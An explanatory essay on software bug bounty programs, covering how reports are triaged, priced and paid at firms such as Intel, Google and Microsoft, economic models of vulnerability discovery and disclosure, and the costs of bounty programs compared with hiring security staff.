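# Bug Bounty Programs as an Outside Search for Hidden Software Flaws

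## How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty program is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws in its software or devices. The organisation publishes a list of products that people may test, rules for testing them and usually a table of rewards. The people who take up the offer are called hunters or security researchers. Some do this full-time, and many do it alongside another job. The organisation pays them only for findings it accepts.

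Bug bounty participants look for vulnerabilities, flaws that let someone break the software's security. For example, an online shop might show each customer an invoice at a web address ending in the invoice number. A customer changes the last digit and sees a stranger's name, address and purchases. The programmers checked that the visitor had logged in but forgot to check that the invoice belonged to that visitor. Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference.

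An ordinary test could easily miss this flaw, because every customer who just follows the links gets the right invoice. Tests before release mostly confirm that software does what its designers wanted, but a vulnerability is usually something extra that the software does. Testers can try only a small share of the possible inputs and settings. They also tend to share the designers' assumptions about how people will behave, and the product keeps changing after they finish. Some flaws, called latent flaws, therefore reach customers without the defenders knowing about them. In *Bug bounties in the Mythos era*, the first reason the security company Sophos gives for running a bounty is that outsiders cover products, configurations and kinds of attack that it cannot fully reproduce in-house.

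Intel's figures give a rough measure of how much outsiders can add. In 2020 the chipmaker dealt with 231 vulnerabilities listed in the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and 105 of them (45%) came through its bounty program. The total excludes flaws that nobody found and any that Intel's engineers fixed before release.

Organisations have other ways to look for flaws. An internal security team can read the source code and look for flaws before release, and its members are paid a salary whether or not they find any. In a penetration test, a company hires specialists to attack a named system for an agreed period and receives their findings at the end. Sophos contrasts this snapshot with the year-round attention a bounty attracts. A vulnerability disclosure program gives outsiders an address for reports and some assurance about how the organisation will treat them,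 but does not pay them.

A bug bounty pays hunters for the flaws they find, so they bear the risk of working unpaid for weeks and finding nothing. In exchange, the organisation gives up control over where they look. When no reports arrive about a product, its owner cannot tell whether the product is sound or nobody looked.

### From submission to payment

Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) describe in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* what happens to a report at Google, where most of them work. Suppose the invoice flaw were in a Google product. The hunter submits a report that gives the steps to reproduce the problem and explains the harm an attacker could do. A Google security engineer then triages the report, checking whether it is real, new, in scope and serious. A report may stay at this stage for a couple of weeks, depending on the workload.

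If the engineer believes the report, he or she files a bug with the team responsible for the product, and a panel votes on the reward, usually within two to three weeks. The panel can turn the report down because it is out of scope, it is a duplicate, or the product is working as intended. Most reports lead to no product bugs, though one report can lead to several if the same mistake turns up in several places. Similarly, Sophos has paid for 1,343 vulnerabilities out of 7,091 submissions since December 2017, about 19%.

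The other 81% includes reports of real vulnerabilities. Some are duplicates, which are reports of a flaw that someone else has already reported, and programs rarely pay for them. Google also closes reports of flaws that its own staff had already found and were working on, and Intel applies the same rule in its terms of April 2026. In these cases, the hunter earns nothing for finding a real flaw. A second report has little value to the buyer, but it has some value for estimating danger, because rediscovery, the independent finding of the same flaw by a second person, suggests that an attacker might find it too.

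Accepted reports get a severity rating. Many programs use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on questions such as whether the attacker can work over a network, whether a victim has to click on something, and how much data the attacker could read or alter. Google sorts flaws by the access they give and the sensitivity of the product. Its reviewers then apply bonuses or penalties for the quality of the report and how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw in practice.

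The company then repairs the flaw, and at Google a security engineer has to verify the repair before the report counts as fixed. Repair tends to take longer than the earlier steps. Intel's page in April 2026 showed an average of under five days to a first response, under a week to triage and more than three weeks to a decision. HackerOne (2026), the largest of the companies that run bounty programs for others, puts the average time to resolve a report at 62 days, down from 135. Over roughly the same years, the number of valid reports still open on its platform rose by 131%. The average can fall while the backlog grows because it normally covers only closed reports, so a flaw that sits in the queue for a year isn't counted until it is resolved. HackerOne sells tools for managing such queues, so it has a reason to stress the backlog.

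Publication is the last step, and it may not happen. Hunters need Intel's written consent before they discuss a flaw with anyone the company has not authorised. When Intel publishes an advisory, it offers to credit the finder by name.

### What sets the price

As of April 2026, Intel's reward table on the platform Intigriti had a row for each type of product and a column for each range of CVSS scores.

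| Product | Low (below 4.0) | Medium (from 4.0) | High (from 7.0) | Critical (from 9.0) | Exceptional (from 9.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | $2,000 | $5,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Firmware | $1,000 | $3,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Software | $500 | $1,500 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cloud services | $250 | $750 | $2,500 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Intel's own IT systems | none | none | none | none | none |

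The top row covers physical products such as processors, where a low-severity flaw pays $2,000 and a critical one $100,000. Firmware, the code built into a device that starts and controls it, pays half as much for a low-severity flaw and less than a third as much for a critical one. The maximum is $10,000 for ordinary software and $5,000 for cloud services, so a critical flaw in an Intel cloud service pays the same as a medium-severity one in an Intel chip. Repair costs may explain this ordering, since a company can fix a service on its own servers in an afternoon but cannot recall a processor from millions of machines. Skill may matter too, because far fewer people can analyze a chip than a web page.

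For hardware flaws, the largest dollar increase is from high to critical. The increase from medium to high is also large, so a hardware flaw scored 7.0 instead of 6.9 is worth $25,000 more. Because CVSS scoring involves judgement, hunters have good reason to argue over a tenth of a point. The last column adds nothing to the one before it.

These are guide prices. Intel describes them as upper limits and keeps the final amount at its own discretion, weighing the quality of the report and of the demonstration that comes with it. It pays once per underlying flaw, to the first person who reports it. (The accompanying text also gives the range as $500 to $100,000, although the table starts at $250.)

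The bottom row shows the other part of the pricing, scope, which is the list of products and kinds of flaw for which a program accepts reports and pays. Intel pays nothing for flaws in its own website, however severe, or for flaws in pre-release versions, products past their support date, or companies it bought less than six months ago. It also doesn't pay for attacks that require opening a computer's case. Intel still wants reports on many of these, and for them its program works like an unpaid disclosure program.

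Google's table, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, shows the effect of scope by listing rewards for the same kind of mistake in many settings. After July 2024, the invoice flaw, or any other direct object reference, could earn up to $50,000 if it exposed sensitive personal information on one of Google's most important domains. The same flaw was worth $13,337 if it exposed less sensitive data there, and $500 on a low-priority acquisition. Google pays for the harm it avoids, so the reward can differ even when the programming error is identical.

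Microsoft recently widened the scope of its bounties with a policy called "In Scope By Default", under which it also rewards serious findings outside its listed programs, including some in open-source and third-party components. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the change has brought in more than 300 additional reports and cost more than $800,000.

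Looking for vulnerabilities can resemble breaking into a system, which is a crime in many countries. Most programs therefore include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith under the stated rules. Intel promises not to sue or start a law-enforcement investigation over a report if the hunter has followed its terms, but says it cannot make that promise for other companies whose systems the hunter touches.

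### How the practice grew

In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to anyone who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape started the first modern bug bounty program in 1995, for the test version of its Navigator 2.0 browser. Mozilla, which had inherited Netscape's code, began paying for serious flaws in its own products in 2004. The Zero Day Initiative, started in 2005, buys flaws in other companies' software, reports them to those companies for repair, and uses the knowledge to protect its owner's customers in the meantime. Google opened its program in 2010.

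Companies that wanted a bug bounty once had to build one themselves. HackerOne and Bugcrowd, both founded in 2012, turned it into a service. They publish the offers, handle the reports and pass on the payments for many organisations. HackerOne grew out of an exercise in which two Dutch hackers looked for flaws in 100 prominent technology companies, found some in every one, and got no answer from many of the firms they wrote to. In 2016 the United States Department of Defense used HackerOne to run "Hack the Pentagon", the federal government's first bounty, which found 138 vulnerabilities in 24 days.

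### Who may take part, and who else is buying

Public programs accept reports from anyone who meets the eligibility rules. Private, invitation-only programs accept them only from hunters picked by the organisation or the platform, which keeps the number of reports down and lets the organisation share more with people it trusts. Companies often start with a private program. Intel invited a handful of hunters in 2017 and opened its program to the public in 2018. Sophos ran private programs in 2015 and 2016 before its public launch.

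Some large companies supplement their public bounty program with an invitation-only one. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* lists results for four invitation-only hacking events held that year. The June event in Sunnyvale, which covered cloud products, produced 130 reports and $1.6 million in rewards, or about $12,300 per report. The four events paid about $2.9 million in total. If Google's total for the year includes that money, as seems likely, about a sixth of its bounty spending went to researchers invited to these events.

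A hunter who finds a serious flaw may also be able to sell it to an exploit broker, which buys vulnerabilities, usually with working attack code, and resells them to governments or others who want to use them. The broker's business depends on the flaws remaining unfixed. Zerodium, an American broker founded in 2015, published a price list ranging from $5,000 to $1.5 million, and in 2019 it raised its top offer for an attack on Android phones to $2.5 million. In January 2025 it replaced its website with a single contact page.

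Comparing such prices with Intel's $100,000 exaggerates the temptation to sell to a broker. A broker pays for a reliable attack on a product that millions of people carry, and turning a flaw into such an attack can take far longer than writing a report. A broker would have very little interest in the invoice flaw, since it exposes only one shop, which can fix it the day it learns of it. Competition from brokers matters for phones, browsers and operating systems, but much less for the ordinary websites that many programs cover.

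### How large the programs are

According to TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025*, Google paid $17.1 million to 747 hunters that year and has paid $81.6 million since 2010. The 2025 payments made up more than a fifth of that total. Microsoft's program now pays slightly more. It paid over $20 million to 562 hunters for 2,531 eligible reports between July 2025 and June 2026, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. That is roughly $7,900 a report. For the year before, Microsoft (2025) reported paying $17 million to 344 hunters. The number of people paid grew much faster than the money, so the average per person fell from about $49,000 to about $36,000.

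Organisations on HackerOne paid out $89.1 million in the year to June 2026, and the company counts 92,194 valid reports, meaning those confirmed in triage as real vulnerabilities in scope. That is about $970 per valid report. The average bounty is probably higher, because some of those reports may have gone to programs that pay nothing.

Most of the money comes from a few customers. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025* (2025) drew on 1,950 programs and put total payments for the previous year at $81 million. SC Media's *HackerOne bug bounties increase* gives an average of almost $42,000 per active program for that year, but also reports that the 100 largest paid $51 million between them, an average of $510,000 each. The others therefore paid an average of around $16,000, less than Intel pays for a single high-severity hardware flaw. Small programs have also been easier to stop.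 In 2026 several, including the one for the data-transfer tool curl, paused or ended their payments because of a flood of AI-written reports and automated bug hunting, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*.

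## Economic models of paying for flaws

A bounty makes economic sense if outsiders find flaws that salaried testers would miss, and if there is a price that both the organisation and the hunter would accept. Computer scientists and economists have modelled both conditions, in some cases years before bounties became common.

### Why different testers find different flaws

*Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species, and the limits of software reliability* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) sets out to explain why large programs become reliable so slowly, starting from the fact that some bugs are much easier to trigger than others. A bug that one random test in 100 triggers has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 tests, while a bug that only one test in 100,000 triggers has a 99.5% chance. In general, if a share Eᵢ of all tests triggers bug i, the bug survives t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt).

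The chance that any one bug remains undetected falls exponentially with testing. A large program improves much more slowly, because testers find the easy bugs early and are left with the hard ones. Brady and colleagues showed that over a wide range the chance that the next test fails is about k/t, where t is the amount of testing so far and k is a constant that depends on the program and on how much of it the tests cover. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate. Software that runs for 10,000 hours between failures needs at least about 10,000 hours of testing.

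A counting argument gives an upper limit of the same form. If every failure leads to a repair, the expected number of repairs after t tests is the sum of the failure rates over those tests. The failure rate never rises, so this sum is at least t times the final rate. The sum also can't exceed N₀, the number of bugs at the start, so the final rate is at most N₀/t.

The number of bugs left falls only with the logarithm of t. Where the k/t rule holds, a team finds about as many new bugs between its 10,000th and 100,000th tests as between its 1,000th and 10,000th, even though it runs ten times as many tests.

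All this assumes random tests. Real testers concentrate on the uses they expect and the areas they know, so they can make one part of a program very reliable and learn almost nothing about the rest. Brady and colleagues had seen this in their own work, where a debugging team would quickly reach diminishing returns and pass the software to another tester, who soon found several important bugs. They concluded that different testers should often work in parallel rather than one after another. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to bounties in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. They treated each hunter's skills and habits as a new environment for the software, which may bring out bugs nobody else would see.

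The original model is about reliability, and it assumes that repairs work and don't create new bugs. Attackers choose their inputs on purpose, so the k/t rule may not describe how quickly they find vulnerabilities. The case for bounties depends more on the claim that testers differ. That claim would be doubtful if hunters mostly reported flaws the in-house team already knew, or if a single hunter kept finding flaws in the same program at a steady rate.

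### What a report is worth

The simplest estimate of a report's value multiplies the harm an attack would do by the chance that an attacker finds the flaw before the vendor fixes it. If an attack would cost $2 million and that chance is 5%, a report that leads to a fix is worth 0.05 × $2,000,000 = $100,000. A vendor should pay somewhat less, since triage and repair also cost money. Much of the harm may also fall on customers, and a vendor that counts only half of the $2 million will value the report at $50,000.

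Severity alone is a poor guide to the value of finding a flaw. Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, note that the vendor's own staff might have found a severe flaw in time anyway. Attackers might also never have found it, or found it only after the software had gone out of use. Reward tables based on CVSS scores do not account for these possibilities.

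The estimate also assumes that a report makes the harm go away. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, disputed this. When a vendor publishes a fix, attackers learn about the flaw, and many users take months to install the fix. Rescorla called the cost of the attacks that follow publication C_pub. If an attacker finds the flaw first, there is an extra cost, C_priv, from the period when only the attacker and a few associates know about it. A researcher who reports a flaw brings on C_pub for certain. One who keeps quiet risks both costs, but only with probability p_r, the chance that someone else finds the flaw. Reporting reduces the expected cost of attacks only if

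p_r × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

In the example, keeping quiet has an expected cost of $100,000. Reporting the flaw is worthwhile only if attacks on people who haven't installed the fix cost less than that. If the chance of rediscovery is 5%, the secret attacks would have to do more than 19 times as much damage as the public ones for reporting to be worthwhile.

Rescorla assumed that attackers make all the rediscoveries, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws, and that people find flaws in random order, which weakens it. If each remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next, the probability that a given flaw will be rediscovered (p_r) can't be larger than the share of all flaws that anyone finds during the software's life. That share is tiny if the number of flaws is practically endless.

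To test whether bug hunting was reducing the number of flaws left to find, he checked whether discoveries slowed as software aged. He examined four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0, and separately grouped flaws from a public database by the year they entered the software. Only the flaws introduced in 1999 showed a clear decline in discoveries. Even ignoring biases that exaggerated the decline, he estimated that half the flaws would remain after about 2.5 years, or 3.5 years by another figure in the same paper.

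Rescorla argued that delay has some value even if someone eventually finds every flaw, because people would rather suffer a loss later than now. He calculated that at a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting would be worthwhile only if discovery by an attacker were at least about 12% more costly than discovery by a friendly researcher. At a rate of 12%, it would have to be about 52% more costly.

Rescorla limited the argument to routine flaws of known kinds and accepted that it changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without disclosing it. That exception is important for website bounties because customers have nothing to install when the shop in the earlier example fixes its invoice pages, so C_pub is close to zero. His objection is more serious for firmware and other products whose owners rarely update them.

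In *Bug Auctions* (2004), Ozment challenged the assumption that flaws are found in random order, citing Brady and colleagues for the view that some are easier to find than others. He added that even if flaws were scattered at random, people who search with the same methods would tend to find the same ones. According to Atefi and colleagues, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005) found 14 rediscovered flaws in Microsoft's security bulletins, or 7.69% of all those listed. In their own, much larger set of browser data, Atefi and colleagues found rediscovery rates between about 4% and 12%, depending on the browser and release.

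At a rediscovery rate of 7.69%, secret attacks would still have to cost 12 times as much as public ones in Rescorla's inequality, so the rate alone doesn't settle the argument. But bulletins are likely to miss attackers, who have no reason to report what they find, and anyone who would have found the flaw later if the vendor had not fixed it. The chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life is therefore probably higher.

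Ozment's evidence that hunting for flaws uses up the stock of them weakened with more data. In later work with Stuart Schechter on the operating system OpenBSD, he found that the decline began later and was slower than he had estimated in 2005. In *Improving Vulnerability Discovery Models*, he also criticised other researchers' forecasting models for treating each discovery as independent of the others.

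Frequent rediscovery or a clear decline in discoveries as software ages would undermine Rescorla's argument. If independent searchers almost never found the same flaw, Ozment's reply would fail, at least for products that users have to patch themselves.

### What the hunter needs to earn

For a hunter, the reward multiplied by the chance of getting it has to cover the cost of the search. Suppose the $100,000 flaw takes 200 hours to find and the hunter values an hour at $100, so the search costs $20,000. If the hunter has a 1 in 4 chance of finding the flaw first, the reward has to be at least $80,000. Any reward between $80,000 and $100,000 suits both sides.

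Now suppose more competitors join and the hunter's chance falls to 1 in 8. The required reward doubles to $160,000, which is more than the report is worth, so no trade takes place. The required reward rises because more people are paying for searches that earn them nothing, even though the flaw is no harder to find. If eight equally good hunters each spend $20,000 and one is sure to find the flaw, they spend $160,000 in total.

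In practice, some hunters would leave. With a reward of $100,000, hunting isn't worthwhile if the chance of winning is below 1 in 5, so the number of hunters should settle where the chance is about 1 in 5.

Extra hunters reduce one another's chances only when they look for the same flaws, as when ten people use the same scanner and mostly produce duplicates. Hunters with different specialities can each find something new, so this competition need not contradict Brady and colleagues' case for having many testers. If many hunters can find a flaw, attackers probably can too, so competition may make a report more valuable while making any particular hunter less likely to be paid.

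The value people place on an hour of their time, $100 in this example, varies widely. Someone who values an hour at $25 would accept a $20,000 reward for the same search with a 1 in 4 chance of success. Some people hunt partly for reputation or enjoyment, and Ozment notes that an ordinary user may find a flaw by accident, at no cost.

Once a hunter has found a flaw, the 200 hours are already spent, and almost any payment is better than none. A vendor could take advantage of this by paying less than it had led hunters to expect, but hunters would remember that when choosing where to search next.

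If this account is right, higher rewards should bring in more valuable reports. Wang and colleagues found that the number of flaws reported at Google rose with the reward, a positive elasticity of supply. The account also implies that hunters will leave crowded programs. If they stayed for years while earning less than their time was worth, money would be a poor explanation of why they hunt.

### Letting the price rise

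A vendor seldom knows how many hours a search for flaws will take or how many people are searching. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) proposed using the market to find out. Schechter wanted a measure of security that buyers could understand, because without one a vendor gains little by making a more secure product. His measure, the cost to break, is the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in a system.

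If a vendor offers $10,000 for each new vulnerability, fixes everything people report and then receives no more reports, Schechter would conclude that breaking the product costs at least $10,000. The vendor can also pay for a working attack on a competitor's product. If the attack costs only $4,000, the competitor's product is easier to break. A trusted third party would confirm the purchase without passing the details to the competitor.

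An unclaimed reward supports this conclusion only if capable people know about the offer and have tried to claim it. Even a large reward doesn't make a product safe in absolute terms because, as Ozment points out, the information that a widely used product protects is almost certainly worth far more than any reward.

Schechter also saw that a fixed reward could be wasteful, since a vendor that offers $10,000 may pay that much for a flaw someone would have reported for $500. He suggested starting low and raising the reward over time. If finding a flaw costs one tester $3,000 and the next cheapest tester $7,000, the first can't safely wait until the reward passes $7,000, because the second would then find the flaw and claim the money.

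Ozment recognised this as a kind of auction. In a Dutch auction, the seller starts with a high price and lowers it until someone buys. Here there is one buyer, the price starts low, and it rises until a tester agrees to sell. In the notation of Maillart and colleagues, the reward at time t is

R(t) = R₀ + εt,

where R₀ is the starting reward and ε is the amount added in each period. After every accepted report, the reward goes back to R₀. Only the first person to report a flaw earns anything, and a less important flaw earns a fraction of the current reward.

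In Ozment's example, the reward starts at $100 and reaches $436 after two weeks without a report. Ozment writes that it grows by $1 a day, but his calculation uses $1 an hour, or $24 a day. His formula for the budget is the rate of increase times the length of the program, plus the starting reward, R₀, for each flaw. At $24 a day, a year-long program that starts each round at $250 and buys 20 flaws at full price would cost at most $8,760 + $5,000 = $13,760.

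However, a hunter who has already found a flaw may wait to report it. Each day of waiting adds ε to the reward, R, but carries a risk, h, that someone else will report the flaw first. Leaving aside the resets, it pays to wait as long as ε is greater than h × R, so the hunter reports when the reward reaches ε/h. If the reward starts at $100 and rises by $24 a day, a hunter facing a 1% daily risk reports at $2,400, after about 96 days. If the daily risk is 0.1%, the hunter waits almost three years, until the reward reaches $24,000. The flaw stays unfixed during the wait, which exposes customers if the product is already on sale.

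Raising the rate at which the reward grows doesn't make a hunter who has already found a flaw report it sooner. If the reward grows by $48 a day, the hunter facing a 1% daily risk waits about 98 days and collects $4,800. The vendor has paid twice as much for a slightly later report. A faster increase does help with people who haven't started searching, because the reward covers their costs sooner. The vendor therefore has to set one rate for both groups without knowing the cost of a search or the daily risk. Maillart and colleagues list similar unknowns, including the amount of work, the number of competitors and how often their reports will overlap.

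Resets make waiting riskier, since another person's report of any flaw sends the reward back to R₀. A higher starting reward also shortens the wait. Ozment recommended a high starting reward for the first rounds, mainly because testers have to learn the product before they can find anything, and those who have learned it are likely to stay for later rounds.

Rescorla's objection applies here too. If rediscovery is so rare that h is practically zero, a hunter has no reason to stop waiting. Ozment accepted that an increasing reward might then be useless after release. The program could still help with testing before release and with comparing products.

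Ozment raised several other problems. Testers might agree to hold back reports, so he advised keeping the number of testers secret. An engineer could plant a flaw for a friend to report. A vendor might refuse to pay or end the program early, so he wanted a third party to judge reports and hold the prize money. Platforms such as HackerOne now do some of this work. He also expected a product's release to bring a burst of new reports, because customers use it in ways that testers never tried, and this could make a promised reward expensive.

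Schechter's measure would fail if attackers kept breaking products cheaply while large, well-known rewards for the same kinds of flaw went unclaimed. To test the auction model, researchers would need to know when hunters found their flaws as well as when they reported them. If hunters reported immediately even though the reward was rising and no rival was close to finding the same flaw, the model would be wrong, because it predicts that they would wait.

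### Experts, novices and criminals

Unlike most of the examples so far, the model by Gal-Or and co-authors (2024) distinguishes between types of hunters. According to Wang and colleagues, it compares the incentives and effort of three groups: expert white hats and non-expert white hats, who report the flaws they find, and black hats, who look for flaws to exploit.

Skill may matter because it changes which searches are worth a hunter's time. A novice might need 1,000 hours, valued at $25 each, to look for the $100,000 flaw, and have only a 1 in 20 chance of being paid. The search would then be worthwhile only for a reward of at least $500,000. The same novice could spend ten hours looking for a simple flaw with a 1 in 4 chance of success, which would be worthwhile for $1,000. Lower rewards may therefore attract different people from the top rewards. If so, raising only the top rewards should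 bring in more reports of severe flaws from a small number of skilled hunters. A general rise in reports, with no shift towards severe flaws, would be evidence that the two levels of reward do not attract different groups.

Black hats compare the reward with what they could earn from an attack or a sale. Ozment reasons that a vendor will eventually hear about any flaw in circulation unless the flaw is worth more than the reward to its finder or to a buyer. The risk of prison helps the vendor, because a criminal may prefer a legal $50,000 to an illegal $60,000.

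A dishonest hunter can also report a flaw for the bounty and then sell it to attackers as one that the vendor knows about but hasn't fixed. Ozment thought that a bounty on released software could therefore make it temporarily less secure. He proposed withholding part of the reward if attacks appeared before the fix, but this deters a resale only when the withheld part is larger than the attacker's offer. If attacks on flaws between report and repair rose more in products with a bounty than in similar products without one, that would support his worry.

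### Who pays for checking

In most programs the vendor pays for triage, and Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016) analysed why this leads hunters to submit too many reports. For example, a hunter might have a lead with a 20% chance of being a real flaw worth $1,000. Writing it up costs $10 of the hunter's time, checking it first would cost $60, and triage costs the vendor $100.

Sending the lead unchecked earns the hunter $200 − $10 = $190 on average. Checking first and sending only a real flaw earns $200 − $60 − $2 = $138. The hunter therefore sends every lead, and the vendor spends $500 on five checks to find one flaw. If the hunter had checked the five leads instead, the checks would have cost $300, plus $100 for the vendor to confirm the real flaw.

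Schechter's market, as Ozment describes it, includes two remedies. Every report must come with a program that exploits the flaw, which makes a false claim harder to write and easier to reject. Testers may also have to pay a fee that covers the cost of handling a report. With a $100 fee, sending the lead unchecked earns $90 on average, while checking first earns $118, so it now pays to check. In general, if p is the chance that the lead is real, checking pays when

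(1 − p) × (cost of writing up + fee) > cost of checking.

A fee also deters honest people, particularly beginners and anyone who doubts that the vendor will judge a report fairly. If hunters send bad reports because checking isn't worth the effort, a fee should reduce invalid reports much more than valid ones. If both fall by the same proportion, the hunters probably couldn't tell good leads from bad ones. The formula also fits the surge in AI-written reports in 2026, since hunters lose much less by sending a bad report when a tool can write it with little effort.

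## What single programs have cost and yielded

Some vendors have published enough about their programs, or let researchers see enough, to work out what each flaw cost them. Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, studied about three years of payments for two web browsers, Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties, an average of roughly $1,160. Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 bounties, or $3,000 each. (Some news reports misprinted the 190 as 109, which would make the average more than $5,200.)

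Vendors publish security advisories that list the flaws they have patched. Bounty reports accounted for 28% of the patched vulnerabilities in Chrome's advisories over the period and 24% of those in Firefox's. The two companies' staff and outsiders who received no bounty presumably found the rest.

Google bought 2.6 times as many flaws as Mozilla for almost the same money, and the difference in how they set rewards may be part of the reason. Mozilla paid a flat $3,000. Google usually paid $500 or $1,000 but paid much more for some serious flaws, such as $10,000. If 95% of rewards were $700 and 5% were $10,000, the average would be $1,165, close to Google's actual average. Google could advertise a $10,000 prize while spending far less on a typical flaw, and the prize would especially attract hunters who overrated their chances. Varied rewards also let a vendor buy minor flaws that aren't worth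 $3,000, which gives beginners something to look for.

A comparison of two programs can't show that the rewards caused the difference. Chrome may have drawn more hunters because they liked the product or wanted to work at Google. Firefox also had far more critical flaws, which Finifter and colleagues attribute to the browsers' designs. Chrome gave few privileges to the code that handles web pages, so an attacker who took control of that code still had limited access to the rest of the computer. Mozilla's $3,000 therefore bought a more serious flaw on average than Google's $1,160.

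### Are bounties cheaper than staff?

Finifter and colleagues concluded that the Chrome and Firefox programs compared well with hiring full-time security researchers. Chrome's program cost $485 a day and Firefox's cost $658, according to SecurityWeek's *Bug Bounty Programs More Cost-Effective Than Hiring Security Experts*. The study's estimate for one member of a browser security team was about $500 a day, assuming a $100,000 salary and 50% in overheads.

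The $500 is a loose figure. An employee who costs $150,000 a year costs $411 per calendar day, and bounty programs run at weekends. On that basis Chrome's program cost as much as 1.2 employees and Firefox's as much as 1.6. (Dividing the totals by three full years gives about $530 and $520 a day, so the study probably counted the days differently for each program.)

Google paid 371 bounties for flaws in stable releases, the versions that ordinary people use, while its most productive internal researcher found 263 vulnerabilities. Those bounties cost about $400,000 in total, or $1,080 each. If finding the 263 vulnerabilities took the researcher three years at a cost of $150,000 a year, each one cost about $1,710. That is 1.6 times Google's average bounty but much less than Mozilla's $3,000.

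SecurityWeek reported that bounties could be two to hundreds of times more cost-effective than staff. The multiple depends on how many flaws an employee finds. Someone who finds one a month costs $12,500 per flaw, about 11 times Chrome's average bounty. Someone who finds one a year costs about 130 times the average bounty per flaw. But employees also review designs, write fixes and build defences such as Chrome's restricted privileges, and a count of flaws found doesn't include the flaws they prevented.

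The bounty figures also leave out some costs. Mozilla's total equals 190 rewards of $3,000, so it includes nothing for triage. The cost of repairs is also missing, but this matters less to the comparison because a vendor has to repair a flaw no matter who finds it.

The cost figures also omit hunters' unpaid time. Most people who received a reward from either program received only one, and the work did not usually pay as well as a full-time job. A vendor can reasonably leave those hours out of its own accounts, but hunters still give up the time, and the vendor would have to offer more if they stopped accepting those terms.

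Paying a very productive hunter a salary can be cheaper than paying bounties. An employee who costs $150,000 a year breaks even by finding 50 flaws a year if bounties average $3,000, or about 130 at Chrome's average. Google and Mozilla each hired at least three people who had done well in their programs, so both evidently saw bounties and salaries as complements.

Browsers may be unusually well suited to bounties. Finifter and colleagues expected programs to work better for well-known software and to be less useful where a security failure costs the vendor little. Microsoft, which now pays out more than Google, still argued in 2013 that bounties did not give the best return on investment per bug.

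### HackerOne programs and a London salary

Walshe and Simpson, in *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs*, made a similar comparison for a much wider range of organisations. They collected data on 212 HackerOne programs in December 2018 and January 2019 and divided each program's total cost by the days since its launch. The average was $230 a day, or about $84,000 a year. A program could be expected to receive 156 valid reports a year, at roughly $540 each.

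Many programs cost $250 a day or less, but a few cost far more. PayPal's cost $3,766 a day. The internet company Oath's cost $2,730 a day, and hunters had found more than 5,000 vulnerabilities through it. In the first week of its program, the delivery company Postmates paid $26,124 for 75 flaws, about $350 each. Walshe and Simpson expected the program's daily cost to fall once hunters had reported the obvious flaws.

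The paper compares the average program's cost with that of hiring an average London software engineer on £41,700 a year, or $51,708 at the time. Recruitment is assumed to add 10 to 17 weeks' pay, and the midpoint of that range brings the total to $65,133. The average program therefore cost more than one engineer and less than two. The 95% confidence interval for its cost runs from about $46,000 to $122,000 a year, so the data are also consistent with an average below the cost of one engineer.

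The choice of salary affects the comparison more than this uncertainty does. Walshe and Simpson counted no overheads beyond hiring, and their engineer was not a security specialist. The average HackerOne program cost little more than half as much as the $150,000 employee in the browser study. The Chrome and Firefox programs each cost as much as three or four of the London engineers, although Finifter and colleagues had equated the same bounty payments with the cost of about one employee.

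Walshe and Simpson acknowledge that the comparison is of limited use unless one knows how productive the engineers are. Sridhar and Ng (2021) also found evidence in a large private dataset that bounties are cost-effective. Ng worked at HackerOne, which stands to benefit from that conclusion.

An organisation that budgets $84,000 a year also cannot safely expect the 13 critical flaws a year that Walshe and Simpson forecast. At their average of $7,924 each, those flaws alone would cost $103,000. The mismatch may arise because the severity figures come from the 3,000 most recently disclosed reports, while the annual cost is an average over the whole life of each program. The reports that organisations disclose might also be unrepresentative.

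Programs with higher average bounties did not receive many more reports. Differences in the average bounty accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the number of reports. (The paper gives a correlation of 0.02295, but its other figures imply 0.2296, so the decimal point is probably misplaced.) This is weak evidence about the effect of raising rewards, because a program's average bounty also depends on how severe its flaws are.

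### The first Hack the Pentagon

The pilot began on April 18, 2016, and covered five Pentagon websites. A Department of Defense document records 1,410 participants and 1,189 reports, the first after 13 minutes. Of these reports, 138 (about 12%) were valid and unique. According to the US Digital Service's *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, 250 participants submitted at least one report, and the department fixed all 138 flaws.

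The contract cost $150,000, or just under $1,100 for each of the 138 valid reports. About half went to the hunters. FedScoop's *Pentagon expanding bug bounties after inaugural success* puts total bounties at $71,200, with an average of $588. That average implies about 121 payments, so some valid reports may have earned nothing.

The other $78,800 paid for HackerOne's services, which included recruiting hunters, arranging background checks and handling triage. Triage normally takes hundreds of hours, according to the department's document. In this program, the services cost slightly more than the rewards. Adding costs in the same proportion would raise Chrome's average from $1,160 to about $2,440, though a short contest with background checks probably has higher overheads than a permanent program. The $150,000 also seems to leave out the cost of government staff, who held daily calls, settled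 legal questions and stood by to make repairs.

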